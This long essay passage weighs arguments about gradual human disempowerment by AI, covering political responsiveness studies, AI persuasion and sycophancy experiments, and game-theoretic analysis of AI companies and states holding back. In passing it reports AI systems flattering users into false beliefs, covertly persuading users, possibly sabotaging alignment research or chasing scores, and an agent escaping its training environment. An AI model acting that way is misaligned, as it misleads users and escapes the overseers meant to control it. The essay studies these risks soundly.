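Middle-income Americans still often got what they wanted, because they usually agreed with the affluent. The statistical model attributed these shared successes to the affluent. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, found only 185 questions on which majorities of the two groups disagreed. The affluent got their way on 53 percent of these and the middle on 47 percent, a difference that chance could explain. Enns (2015), in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, found that both groups tend to rank policies in much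 the same order, so a government that followed either would often do the same things.

Gilens replied that agreeing with the powerful is not the same as having influence. The 185 disagreements are also weak evidence, because the two groups differed by only about 11 percentage points on average. In *Affluence and Influence* (2012), he had looked at questions on which support differed by at least 10 points, whether or not the majorities disagreed, and found that policy followed the preferences of the affluent and not those of middle-income people. The dispute leaves the size of the inequality in influence uncertain. If ordinary people have been getting good policies because they want what the rich want, they could lose those policies once the two groups' interests diverge, as they might when the rich no longer need workers.

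Later studies covered other countries and periods. *Not Just Money* (Elsässer, Hense and Schäfer, 2021) found that German policy between 1980 and 2013 also followed the preferences of better-off citizens more closely than those of poorer citizens, although private money plays a much smaller part in German campaigns. *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness* (Elkjær and Klitgaard, 2024) reviewed 25 such studies and found that the estimates depended heavily on the choice of statistical model.

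Caughey and Warshaw's *Policy Preferences and Policy Change* (2018) bears more directly on gradual disempowerment because it examines change over time. It compares public opinion with policy in the American states from 1936 to 2014. States whose residents became more liberal or conservative slowly changed their policies to match, and this response grew stronger in later decades. Computers and industrial robots spread widely in those years, but responsiveness did not generally decline. Proponents would not have expected it to, because these technologies never removed the states' need for workers.

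### AI policy as a live case

AI is itself a case where governments have not delivered what many voters want. In the AP-NORC poll *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64 percent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8 percent said it was developing too slowly.

Congress has not yet passed a law to slow AI development. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, describes three major proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would go further by letting the government limit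 how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have also introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI. Any of these bills that have been formally introduced will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless they pass first.

Duvenaud predicted something like this. He expects politicians to promise human oversight and protection from automation, find no workable way to deliver either, and disappoint voters at every election. He also thinks that when governments consider a matter important enough, they do not let people vote on it. His example is nuclear weapons, although Switzerland held a national vote in 1962 on whether to ban them. Yet the bills are only months old, and in Gilens and Page's data, even changes that most affluent Americans supported usually failed to pass within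 four years. The poll also asked about the pace of AI, not about any of these bills, and people who agree that AI is moving too fast may disagree about what to do, or care more about prices and health care when they vote.

The European Union both loosened and tightened its AI rules in a single amendment, the Digital Omnibus. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. It also banned apps that use AI to make fake nude images of people, and the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) that the ban had taken effect in December. Much as in interest-group politics long before AI, lawmakers acted quickly against a product with obvious victims and few respectable defenders, but gave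 way on rules that would have cost many companies money and whose benefits are harder to see.

These governments still need their citizens. Nearly all their tax revenue comes from people's work and spending and from companies that employ people, and their armies consist of human soldiers. Their slowness on AI therefore cannot be the result of no longer needing voters. Neither can the weak responsiveness that Gilens and Page measured, since states needed people then too. Finding weak responsiveness again in 2026 is about as likely if skeptics are right as if proponents are.

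Weak responsiveness makes one version of the skeptics' case harder to defend. If voting has little effect even now, people would have less to fall back on when their work no longer gave them bargaining power. But this matters only if people have been protected because governments needed them, which is what proponents and skeptics disagree about.

A decline that followed automation would be better evidence. Researchers could repeat the measurements every few years and compare countries where wages supply a shrinking share of tax revenue with other countries. Suppose a forecaster sees a 60 percent chance that responsiveness would fall further in the first group if the proponents are right, and a 20 percent chance if they are wrong. Finding that gap would favor the proponents by a likelihood ratio of three, and finding no gap would favor the skeptics by a ratio of two. A general decline in democracy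 would not be enough, because one began before AI had replaced many workers. Freedom House, an American organization that rates political rights and civil liberties, has recorded more countries losing freedom than gaining it every year since 2006.

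## Whether AI systems would warn people and be heeded

Citizens the state no longer needed could defend themselves better if they saw the danger while they still had votes and property. Skeptics expect AI to warn them. They argue that AI aligned well enough to run an economy would also give truthful advice, so people would learn what they were about to lose and get help keeping it.

Davidson suggests that giving everyone an AI that represents their political interests could fix many of the problems of overseeing a government run by machines. He also thinks that people will understand gradual disempowerment much better once it has begun, so most of the work on it can wait. However, waiting is safe only if people get warnings early enough to act on them.

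Duvenaud accepted that truthful advisers might be enough, but asked why political leaders today so often appoint or listen to bad ones. Another participant thought AI advisers would be more likely to warn people of imminent death than of a future much worse than it could have been. Someone who gets richer every year while humanity's share of wealth shrinks may not think to ask for a warning.

### Could AI stay only partly aligned?

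Davidson thinks gradual disempowerment is a distinct danger mainly when AI is only partly aligned, because badly misaligned AI would seize power and fully aligned AI would help people keep it.

He doubts that AI would stay in between for long, because developers would have millions of AI systems work on alignment. He imagines each system thinking more than 100 times as fast as a person, so it would do three centuries of thinking in three years. If the systems were already fairly well aligned, they would make some progress, and their better-aligned successors would make more.

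If the AI systems were too badly aligned to make progress on the research, they might be sabotaging it, which is the familiar danger of power-seeking AI. Or they might be working only for high scores, without caring whether the research succeeded. Davidson expects people to notice the second problem, because such systems would not try to hide it once they had been scored. People would then try again, and might end up with either aligned AI or AI that seeks power. He allows that intermediate alignment could persist through this process, but thinks it less plausible.

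Alignment could also become harder as AI improves. Suppose research removes half of a system's serious flaws each year, but more capable systems doing more complicated work have twice as many. The number of flaws would never fall, even though the researchers succeeded every year. Davidson himself raises a similar possibility, and adds that it may be very hard to work out what a person would want after careful reflection. Krueger worries that a solution may exist but make AI so much less useful that competitors refuse to adopt it.

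Davidson's feedback loop also depends on researchers being able to measure their progress. They can check whether a program runs or whether a system lied about a known fact, but they cannot check now whether a system's advice will leave people with less influence in 30 years. The loop would therefore tend to remove flaws that show up quickly and miss the slow ones that gradual disempowerment requires. Davidson hopes that AI trained to be truthful where people can check will be truthful elsewhere too. If it isn't, intermediate alignment could last much longer than he expects.

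### The market for flattery

Davidson also made the best case against his own view, which is that AI might warn no one of trouble even if developers know how to make it truthful. Customers may prefer a system that praises their choices and agrees with their politics, and companies may not want to sell one that makes the company look bad. A company that keeps telling the public its AI is trustworthy might come to believe it, leaving even its owners and staff without honest advice. Governments would also choose systems that approve of their motives.

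Some companies might still want to offer truthful AI, but the big developers could refuse to supply them, and most people might take warnings from truthful AI's users as an attack. Davidson found this argument more convincing than he had expected but still did not think the risk was large. He argued that AI has to be accurate where customers can check it, and that developers' employees have strong reasons to want the truth for themselves.

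*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on what users reward. It analyzes 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It defines people as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

A chat log rarely shows what someone truly values, so the study mostly measured the potential for harm. It looked for conversations in which Claude could distort a user's beliefs, or in which users let Claude make moral judgments or personal decisions for them. Another copy of Claude rated the potential for harm in each conversation on a four-step scale from none to severe. In a validation test, more than 95 percent of its ratings were within one step of a human's, but that is a loose standard on such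 a short scale.

The most common severe problem was the potential to distort a user's beliefs, which appeared at a severe level in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe problems of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software. In 0.048 percent of all conversations, users showed signs that they had actually adopted a distorted belief. In another 0.018 percent, they had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had written and then regretting it. The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never go back and say so.

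In the conversations involving distorted beliefs, Claude was more likely to agree too readily with what users already thought than to invent facts, which it rarely did. Users then built on its agreement.

Users' ratings matter more for Davidson's argument than the rates do. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, Sharma and colleagues found that those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. Users gave much lower ratings when they had acted against their values, often because they regretted it. User feedback therefore discourages harm that people notice but encourages some that they don't.

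Developers don't have to follow this feedback blindly. AI companies commonly train their systems with a preference model, which predicts which of several responses people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering responses. Picking the responses it scored highest barely changed how often disempowering responses occurred. Anthropic's own data suggest that its models rarely failed their users severely, but that a standard part of their training did little to prevent these failures.

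Problems became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, though this may be because more vulnerable people began using Claude or rating it. Two of the study's four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two helped write the original gradual disempowerment paper. The study is also narrower in scope than that paper. A person can have accurate beliefs and act on their own values while having no influence over the economy or the state, so low rates of these problems are not evidence against gradual disempowerment.

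False advice can also be as persuasive as true advice. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the AI to argue either for or against the theory. It changed people's beliefs in both directions, and it was not consistently more persuasive when it argued for the truth. People rated the AI that promoted the conspiracy as more informative.

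But telling the AI to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories, and later corrections undid the damage. People also wrote much more accurate practice posts for social media after an AI argued against the conspiracy theory, but their posts changed little after it argued in favor. Developers who want to make AI truthful can therefore do a lot.

### Whom the AI serves

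Kulveit thinks Davidson's argument relies on an unclear meaning of "aligned". In one common sense, an aligned AI does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants reasonably well. Kulveit thinks gradual disempowerment could happen with such AI. He agrees that it could not happen if "aligned" meant carrying out what humanity as a whole would want after full reflection. Davidson replied that AI aligned only in the first sense would still worry him much less than AI that seeks power.

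Kulveit expects an institution's AI to serve the institution instead of its leaders. Davidson asked why the leaders would not notice this and change the AI's goals. He also asked why an AI that served the state would not pursue the state's official purposes, such as protecting its people.

Kulveit doubts that a few dozen people really control a state or a large corporation. He thinks the person at the top often serves the institution more than they control it. For example, a tax agency might use an AI that must collect as much revenue as the law allows. If a truthful AI adviser told the minister that this was ruining poor families, the minister might order the agency to be more lenient. The agency's lawyers might then object that this would treat taxpayers unequally, its auditors might object to the breach of procedure, and the finance ministry might object to losing the revenue. The minister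 would have an accurate warning but be unable to act on it alone, because the rules that keep ministers from turning the system into a personal tool also keep them from correcting it.

Davidson's question is harder to answer where one person can order a change, as in a dictatorship or a company with a controlling owner. Even in a divided government, the legislature could change the tax agency's instructions if enough members heeded the warning. Kulveit's account therefore also requires that many officials fail to act together, and whether they would is more a question about coordination than about AI.

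Ordinary people may have more trouble than ministers noticing whom an AI serves. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share who chose it by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30 points. The chatbot was just as influential when the researchers presented it as a bank's and disclosed its interest in the choice. Human advisers with an incentive to promote a fund had significantly less influence.

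More specific disclosure can help people resist persuasion by a chatbot. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), some participants first read a card that disclosed that the chatbot was meant to persuade them and gave its exact instructions. The card made the chatbot less persuasive on all 60 British policy issues in the study, while a simple label had little effect. Citizens could have this protection against a government's AI only if the government published the AI's instructions.

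### How persuasive a warning would be

A truthful AI also has to convince people, and AI can be very convincing in experiments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with laypeople, elite debaters and professional canvassers in almost 19,000 text conversations. The debaters chose the policy issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for cash prizes. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, relative to a non-political conversation, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more. Coaching against the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve the debaters' results.

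AI's persuasive advantage came mostly from volume. It answered almost instantly with messages averaging 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human speed and length, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

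Talking to an AI also led people to give Save the Children 21.3 pence more of a £1 bonus than they otherwise would have, compared with 6.6 pence more after talking to a professional canvasser.

But the effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months. In an earlier experiment, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained after one month.

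These participants had all agreed to a conversation in which someone openly argued with them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a more realistic danger by giving 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. One group's chatbot secretly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The other groups had an ordinary chatbot, and one of those groups also had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

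Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's opinions vary). The open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an open argument.

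The same limit applies to warnings. The result is mildly encouraging for skeptics, because open argument worked far better than secret persuasion, and an honest adviser can argue openly. But people would have to be willing to listen, and the adviser would have to repeat the warning as its effect faded.

Small effects might also add up over years. If the secret chatbot's effect never faded, it would take about 20 months to match the open conversation's immediate effect. If it faded at a constant rate that left 14 percent after ten months, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, the total would level off at about 0.11 standard deviations, below the open conversation's effect. Neither calculation covers a world in which AI writes most of the news and is many people's closest companion, so friends and family hear the same arguments. A proponent would not have expected one hidden agenda to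 change many minds in eight weeks, so the experiment is only weak evidence against the long-run claim.

Observations outside the laboratory also favor the skeptics for now. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, notes that every political campaign and intelligence agency has access to this technology, but he finds no evidence that it works in the real world. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, gives real-world effects more weight than experiments and rates AI's overall persuasive ability between an average person's and an average professional's.

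However, people may be less guarded with AI than with each other. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino 2026) describes studies in which all participants talked to an AI, but some believed it was a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to persuade a machine. This effect would help honest and dishonest AI advisers equally.

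### Who decides what people want

A warning would be of little use to people who no longer minded losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues fear that culture could make people stop minding once AI creates most of it. Davidson replies that people with money would still decide what sells. Even if AI wrote nearly every song and film, it would be writing for human customers, who have strong instincts against dying. He also expects people to turn away from harmful culture, because those whom AI exploited would visibly do badly and lose status, and others would copy those who were flourishing.

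Kulveit thinks this reasoning relies too much on economics, which usually treats people's preferences as given. Culture forms those preferences, so whoever produces most of the culture influences what customers want to buy. His example is the anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan that influence right-wing debate on American Twitter. He says their owners have almost no money, yet they affect the views of Elon Musk, who is more than ten million times richer. Davidson answered that people would own the AI systems that produced culture, and so would still control how those systems influenced what others wanted.

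Duvenaud pointed out that owners competing for profit would still produce clickbait, so ownership does not settle the matter. Davidson's better argument is that culture often changes radically because older generations die, which he does not expect to happen in a world with advanced AI. Duvenaud replied that old people usually lose their cultural influence well before they die, as they stop working and lose touch.

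A reader of the exchange doubted that AI would win audiences over just by producing most of the content. The reader's example was Louis XVI's court, which read Voltaire despite his hostility to it because few writers on its own side were as witty. AI would make wit easy to produce, so if people who wanted humans to stay in charge paid for only 1 percent of all content, theirs might still be about as entertaining as the rest, and audiences could choose the message they preferred. This is a good reply, but it assumes that audiences would still prefer the message that humans should stay in charge.

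Sahoo (2026) argues in *Memetic Capture* that cultural loss is hard to notice because people judge their culture by values that the culture gave them. If so, surveys would be about as likely to find people happy with AI-made culture whether Davidson or Kulveit is right. Sahoo proposes measuring how much of the most widely consumed culture people create, how much say they have in what gets distributed, and how much they interact with each other instead of with AI. These measures would show how much of culture AI had taken over, but Davidson and Kulveit both expect AI to produce most of it. They disagree about whether this would change people's preferences.

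A long experiment could test that more directly. Researchers could give some volunteers mostly AI-made news, entertainment and companionship for a year or two, give others mostly human-made versions, and then let everyone choose freely with their own money. If Davidson is right, the two groups' choices should soon become similar again. If Kulveit is right, each group should keep preferring what it was given. The researchers should also ask both groups, before and after, how much they mind leaving public decisions to AI.

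Such an experiment would miss effects that appear only when a whole society changes together, because the volunteers would still have friends and relatives with ordinary tastes. Comparing language communities that get good AI-made culture at different times could reveal some of these effects.

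## Whether competing companies and states can hold back

People could see what they were losing and still hand over more to AI than they wanted, because any company or state that stopped alone would fall behind. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies warned in *Pacing the Frontier* that AI progress could outrun people's ability to understand or control it, and that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

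Skeptics can accept all of this. What they dispute is that rivals could not hold back jointly.

### Why Davidson expects rivals to agree

Davidson guesses that coordination will not be too hard. Few states and companies lead in AI, governments can regulate the companies, and the leaders will deal with one another repeatedly. Those leaders also have strong selfish reasons to keep control, and AI could help them bargain and check that others keep their promises. At worst, he suggests, the leaders could sit in a bunker while their AI systems fought a fierce economic or military contest, and later take control of whatever the systems had won.

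Holding back would require more people to agree than this suggests. Arguing against his own view, Davidson counted hundreds of senior company staff, officials and owners whose agreement would be needed, and noted that checks and balances make it harder for a democracy to make a deal. A president who promises restraint may also lose the next election to someone who doesn't keep the promise.

A deal among the leaders could limit how capable AI becomes, but millions of hospitals, law firms and government offices would still decide how many people to replace with the AI they already had. Skeptics have a good answer for competition within one country, because governments routinely stop companies from gaining an edge by employing children or dumping waste. No government can do the same to a rival state, so competition between states is harder to restrain.

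### When holding back pays

Davidson thinks the leaders would very likely face a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which cooperation can last even though each side is tempted to cheat. Imagine two AI companies that each decide every year whether to hold back or race. Three payoffs matter:

- R, the reward, is what each company gets in a year when both hold back.
- T, the temptation, is what a company gets by racing while the other holds back.
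- P, the punishment, is what each company gets when both race.

In any single year, a company does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both companies therefore race and get P, although both would prefer R, the payoff if both held back.

If they expect to meet every year, each can hold back for as long as the other does, and race forever once the other has broken the deal. A company that keeps the deal gets R every year. A company that breaks it gets T once and P from then on. Let δ be the weight a company gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's, from 0 if it ignores the future to almost 1 if it is very patient. Keeping the deal is worth R/(1 − δ) in total, and breaking it is worth T + δP/(1 − δ), so a company does at least as well by keeping the deal if

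δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Suppose a company's payoff is 5 if it races ahead while its rivals hold back (T), 3 if they all hold back (R) and 1 if they all race (P). For holding back to be worthwhile, the weight the company gives the next round's payoff relative to this round's (δ) must be at least 2/4, or 0.5, and most companies are more patient than that. If a lead in AI becomes so valuable that T rises to 20, δ must be at least 17/19, or about 0.89.

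The risk that the deal will collapse for other reasons also lowers δ. A company that discounts next year's profits by 5 percent and sees a 10 percent chance of collapse each year has a δ of 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86. It would keep the deal when T is 5 and break it when T is 20.

A leader patient enough to keep such a deal could still accept a slow loss of power. With a δ of 0.9, a leader would hold back even when T is 20, but would value a payoff a hundred years away at less than one thirty-thousandth of the same payoff today. That leader might honor every agreement with rivals and still accept the bargain Krueger fears, a century of wealth and power in exchange for leaving AI unconstrained afterward. Davidson objected that a leader with aligned AI could hand over power to a system that kept representing the leader's interests. Krueger answered that circumstances can force people to choose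 between short-term and long-term goals even when their AI is aligned.

### Cheating, decisive leads and disputes over the gains

The formula assumes that each company discovers cheating within a year. If discovery takes three years, the cheating company collects T three times, and δ must be at least 0.79 when T is 5 and 0.96 when T is 20. Good inspection is therefore most important when companies have the most to gain from a lead.

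Davidson himself gave a reason why inspection might fail. Before one country's AI could trust another's to keep a promise, it would have to examine all of the other system's code and training data for anything faked or hidden. Each country would refuse such an inspection until someone had checked that the inspecting AI would not pass its secrets home.

Arms control has a mixed record of restraining rival states. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it with a huge weapons program. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let American and Soviet inspectors watch the other side destroy its missiles, and both sides destroyed them. Inspectors could find large data centers about as easily as missile bases, but they still wouldn't know what the AI inside had learned to do.

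The formula also applies only if the victim of cheating can retaliate. Suppose a company that races for one year gets so far ahead that nobody can ever catch it, and so earns more every year than it did under the deal. Its P is then higher than R, the required δ is above 1, and no amount of patience makes holding back worthwhile. This problem is more serious for a sudden seizure of power than for gradual disempowerment. If AI replaces people gradually and several competitors stay close together, they can keep punishing one another's cheating for decades.

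A deal is less likely to hold when more competitors have to keep it. If each company has an independent 90 percent chance of keeping its word, the chance that all of them do is 73 percent with three companies and 12 percent with 20. Davidson used 20 companies in a scenario he built to argue against his own view. He expects power to be more concentrated than in that scenario, which would make coordination easier.

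Even a deal that would hold might never get signed. Krueger points out that cooperation usually produces gains with no clearly correct way to split them. If an American company is six months ahead of a Chinese one, a freeze would preserve that lead, so the Chinese company will want to catch up before stopping. AI mediators could propose many fair compromises, but each side could tell its own AI to hold out for more. Davidson adds that people sometimes reject mutually beneficial deals because they think the other side is wicked, citing the conflicts between Israel and the Palestinians and between Russia and Ukraine.

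Duvenaud gave 80,000 Hours two examples of failures that nearly everyone could see coming: efforts to stop a world war can contribute to the problem, and companies grow more bureaucratic over time although everybody recognizes the pattern. The second example is more troubling for Davidson, because a company has a single management and doesn't need a rival's consent to cut its own paperwork. If even one organization can't stop a slow decline it understands, getting a few leaders to agree may not be enough. Skeptics can point out that rival governments have so far avoided nuclear war, which people have also seen coming since 1945. But nuclear war is a sudden and obvious danger, which gives leaders a much stronger reason to hold back than a slow loss of influence would.

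### Anthropic's delay

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the key passage. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

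Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a research group that models AI progress, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought his model slightly understated the effect. The delay is so small because Anthropic's other research continues. For the same reason, the company itself probably loses less than six weeks of progress.

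Amodei also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research that makes future models more capable. This wait is more directly relevant to gradual disempowerment than the training delay, because it limits how quickly a company hands its own work to AI. Lifland estimated that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks, if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of fastest progress.

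Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model, so their result is not an independent check. They explain that the delay is so short because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had argued in an earlier essay that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

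The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the AI race to driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he wrote that Amodei's offer was like slowing down to 85.

Anthropic gave something up by holding back, and no accident forced it to. That counts against the view that competition makes any restraint impossible. But many proponents make the weaker claim that companies hold back only as far as competition allows, and they would have expected a delay of about this size, so the announcement favors the skeptics only slightly.

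Anthropic may also have been unusually free to give up profit, because its founders held a majority of the votes, so the investors who had bought shares eleven days earlier could not have overruled the decision.

Amodei explains how competition itself could spread restraint, a process he calls the "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this a few times. In the formula, employees who prefer cautious employers raise R and lower T. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but worries that candidates name whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about. He also argues that Anthropic's own race toward superintelligence encourages others to race.

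### OpenAI's pauses and the proposal for shared limits

In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model improves through feedback on its attempts at tasks. It then paused training and testing of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after an AI agent escaped from its closed training environment. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying the September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

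The September pause is evidence that a leading company will stop when something alarming happens inside the company. Gradual disempowerment may never involve such an event, because a change like a ministry replacing its last human caseworker would not be treated as an emergency. The pause therefore supports skepticism about a sudden takeover more than skepticism about gradual disempowerment.

OpenAI has also argued that companies need shared rules so that cautious ones don't fall behind. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards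 before passing each one. As Constantin notes, Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In terms of the repeated game, their proposal includes no way to detect cheating and no punishment for it.

They did suggest measuring progress by perplexity, also called pretraining loss. It measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already published the company's figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes him as saying that publishing them gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but that the need for shared safety measures is more urgent.

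Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded within days in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures in return and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that pretraining loss alone would be a poor basis for a limit.

A limit on loss misses everything a model learns in reinforcement learning. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives Kaplan's examples, all OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on an index of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

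Kaplan also thinks companies could cheat while giving up almost nothing, by training a model in a way that makes its loss look worse without making it less capable. Hidden defection of this kind makes cooperation in repeated games hard to sustain. A limit on pretraining alone would also push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behavior. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds, from the same exchange, that companies could use the wait to find better training methods. Kaplan would also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

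Under this proposal, the two companies have made a small sacrifice by publishing figures they would normally keep secret, but neither has given up any capability. The exchange slightly favors the skeptics, because two fierce rivals each matched the other's disclosures, as partners in a repeated game would. It provides little evidence about whether they would accept a limit that hurt them. An agreement among a few companies could also concentrate power. OpenAI itself says competition helps prevent this, and companies that jointly decided how capable AI may become would be competing less.

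Companies may find it easier than states to solve Davidson's inspection problem. Amodei wants the law to require every leading developer to give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. Competing companies could then rely on inspectors who work for none of them. The United States and China have no third party that both would admit to their most secret laboratories.

### The talks between the United States and China

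After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and according to the Chinese account, AI should stay "always under human control" (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this.

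A binding promise to keep humans in control of military decisions would matter a great deal for gradual disempowerment, because governments would still need human officers. But neither the United States nor China has visibly given anything up. Presidents Biden and Xi made a similar declaration about nuclear weapons in 2024, and governments can easily make such statements whether they intend to cooperate or race. The talks therefore provide little evidence for either the proponents or the skeptics. The incident channel is the most useful result so far, because repeated cooperation can collapse when one side mistakes an accident for cheating.

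American advocates of restraint disagree about how to get more of it from China. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, so a deal with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and resume only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, and he supports three bills meant to hold China back. Holding China back would give American companies more time to be careful, but it would also give China a reason to see American calls for restraint as an attempt to stay ahead.

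## How much each premise adds to the estimate of risk

A reader can combine their probabilities for the five premises by multiplying them. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, so the probability for restraint, which comes last, is the chance that competitors fail to hold back if the other four premises are true.

The table gives invented probabilities that each premise turns out badly for people, with one set for a confident proponent and one for a confident skeptic.

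| Premise | Proponent | Skeptic | Ratio | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 10% |
| Property | 80% | 30% | 2.7 | 24% |
| Political responsiveness | 80% | 40% | 2.0 | 17% |
| AI advice | 80% | 30% | 2.7 | 24% |
| Restraint among competitors | 85% | 30% | 2.8 | 25% |
| All five together | 39% | 0.65% | 60 | 100% |

The proponent's and the skeptic's overall estimates differ by a factor of sixty, although their estimates for any one premise always differ by less than a factor of three. Each could find the other's answer on every premise reasonable and still be very surprised by the other's overall estimate.

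The last column shows each premise's share of the gap, calculated with logarithms because they turn multiplication into addition. The exact ratio of the totals is 60.4, and its natural logarithm is 4.10. The ratio for automation is 1.5, and its natural logarithm is 0.41, so automation accounts for about 10 percent of the gap.

### Why automation may explain so little

Automation explains the least of this gap, although people argue about it more than about any other premise. Both forecasters think AI will probably replace nearly all human work eventually, but they disagree about what would happen to people afterward.

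If the skeptic accepted the proponent's figure for automation and changed nothing else, the skeptic's total would rise from 0.65 to 0.97 percent. Accepting only the proponent's figure for restraint would raise it to 1.8 percent. No single change would raise the total above 2 percent, so winning the argument over one premise is unlikely to convert the skeptic. The proponent's total would move by more percentage points, falling from 39 to 26 percent with the skeptic's figure for automation, or to 14 percent with the skeptic's figure for restraint.

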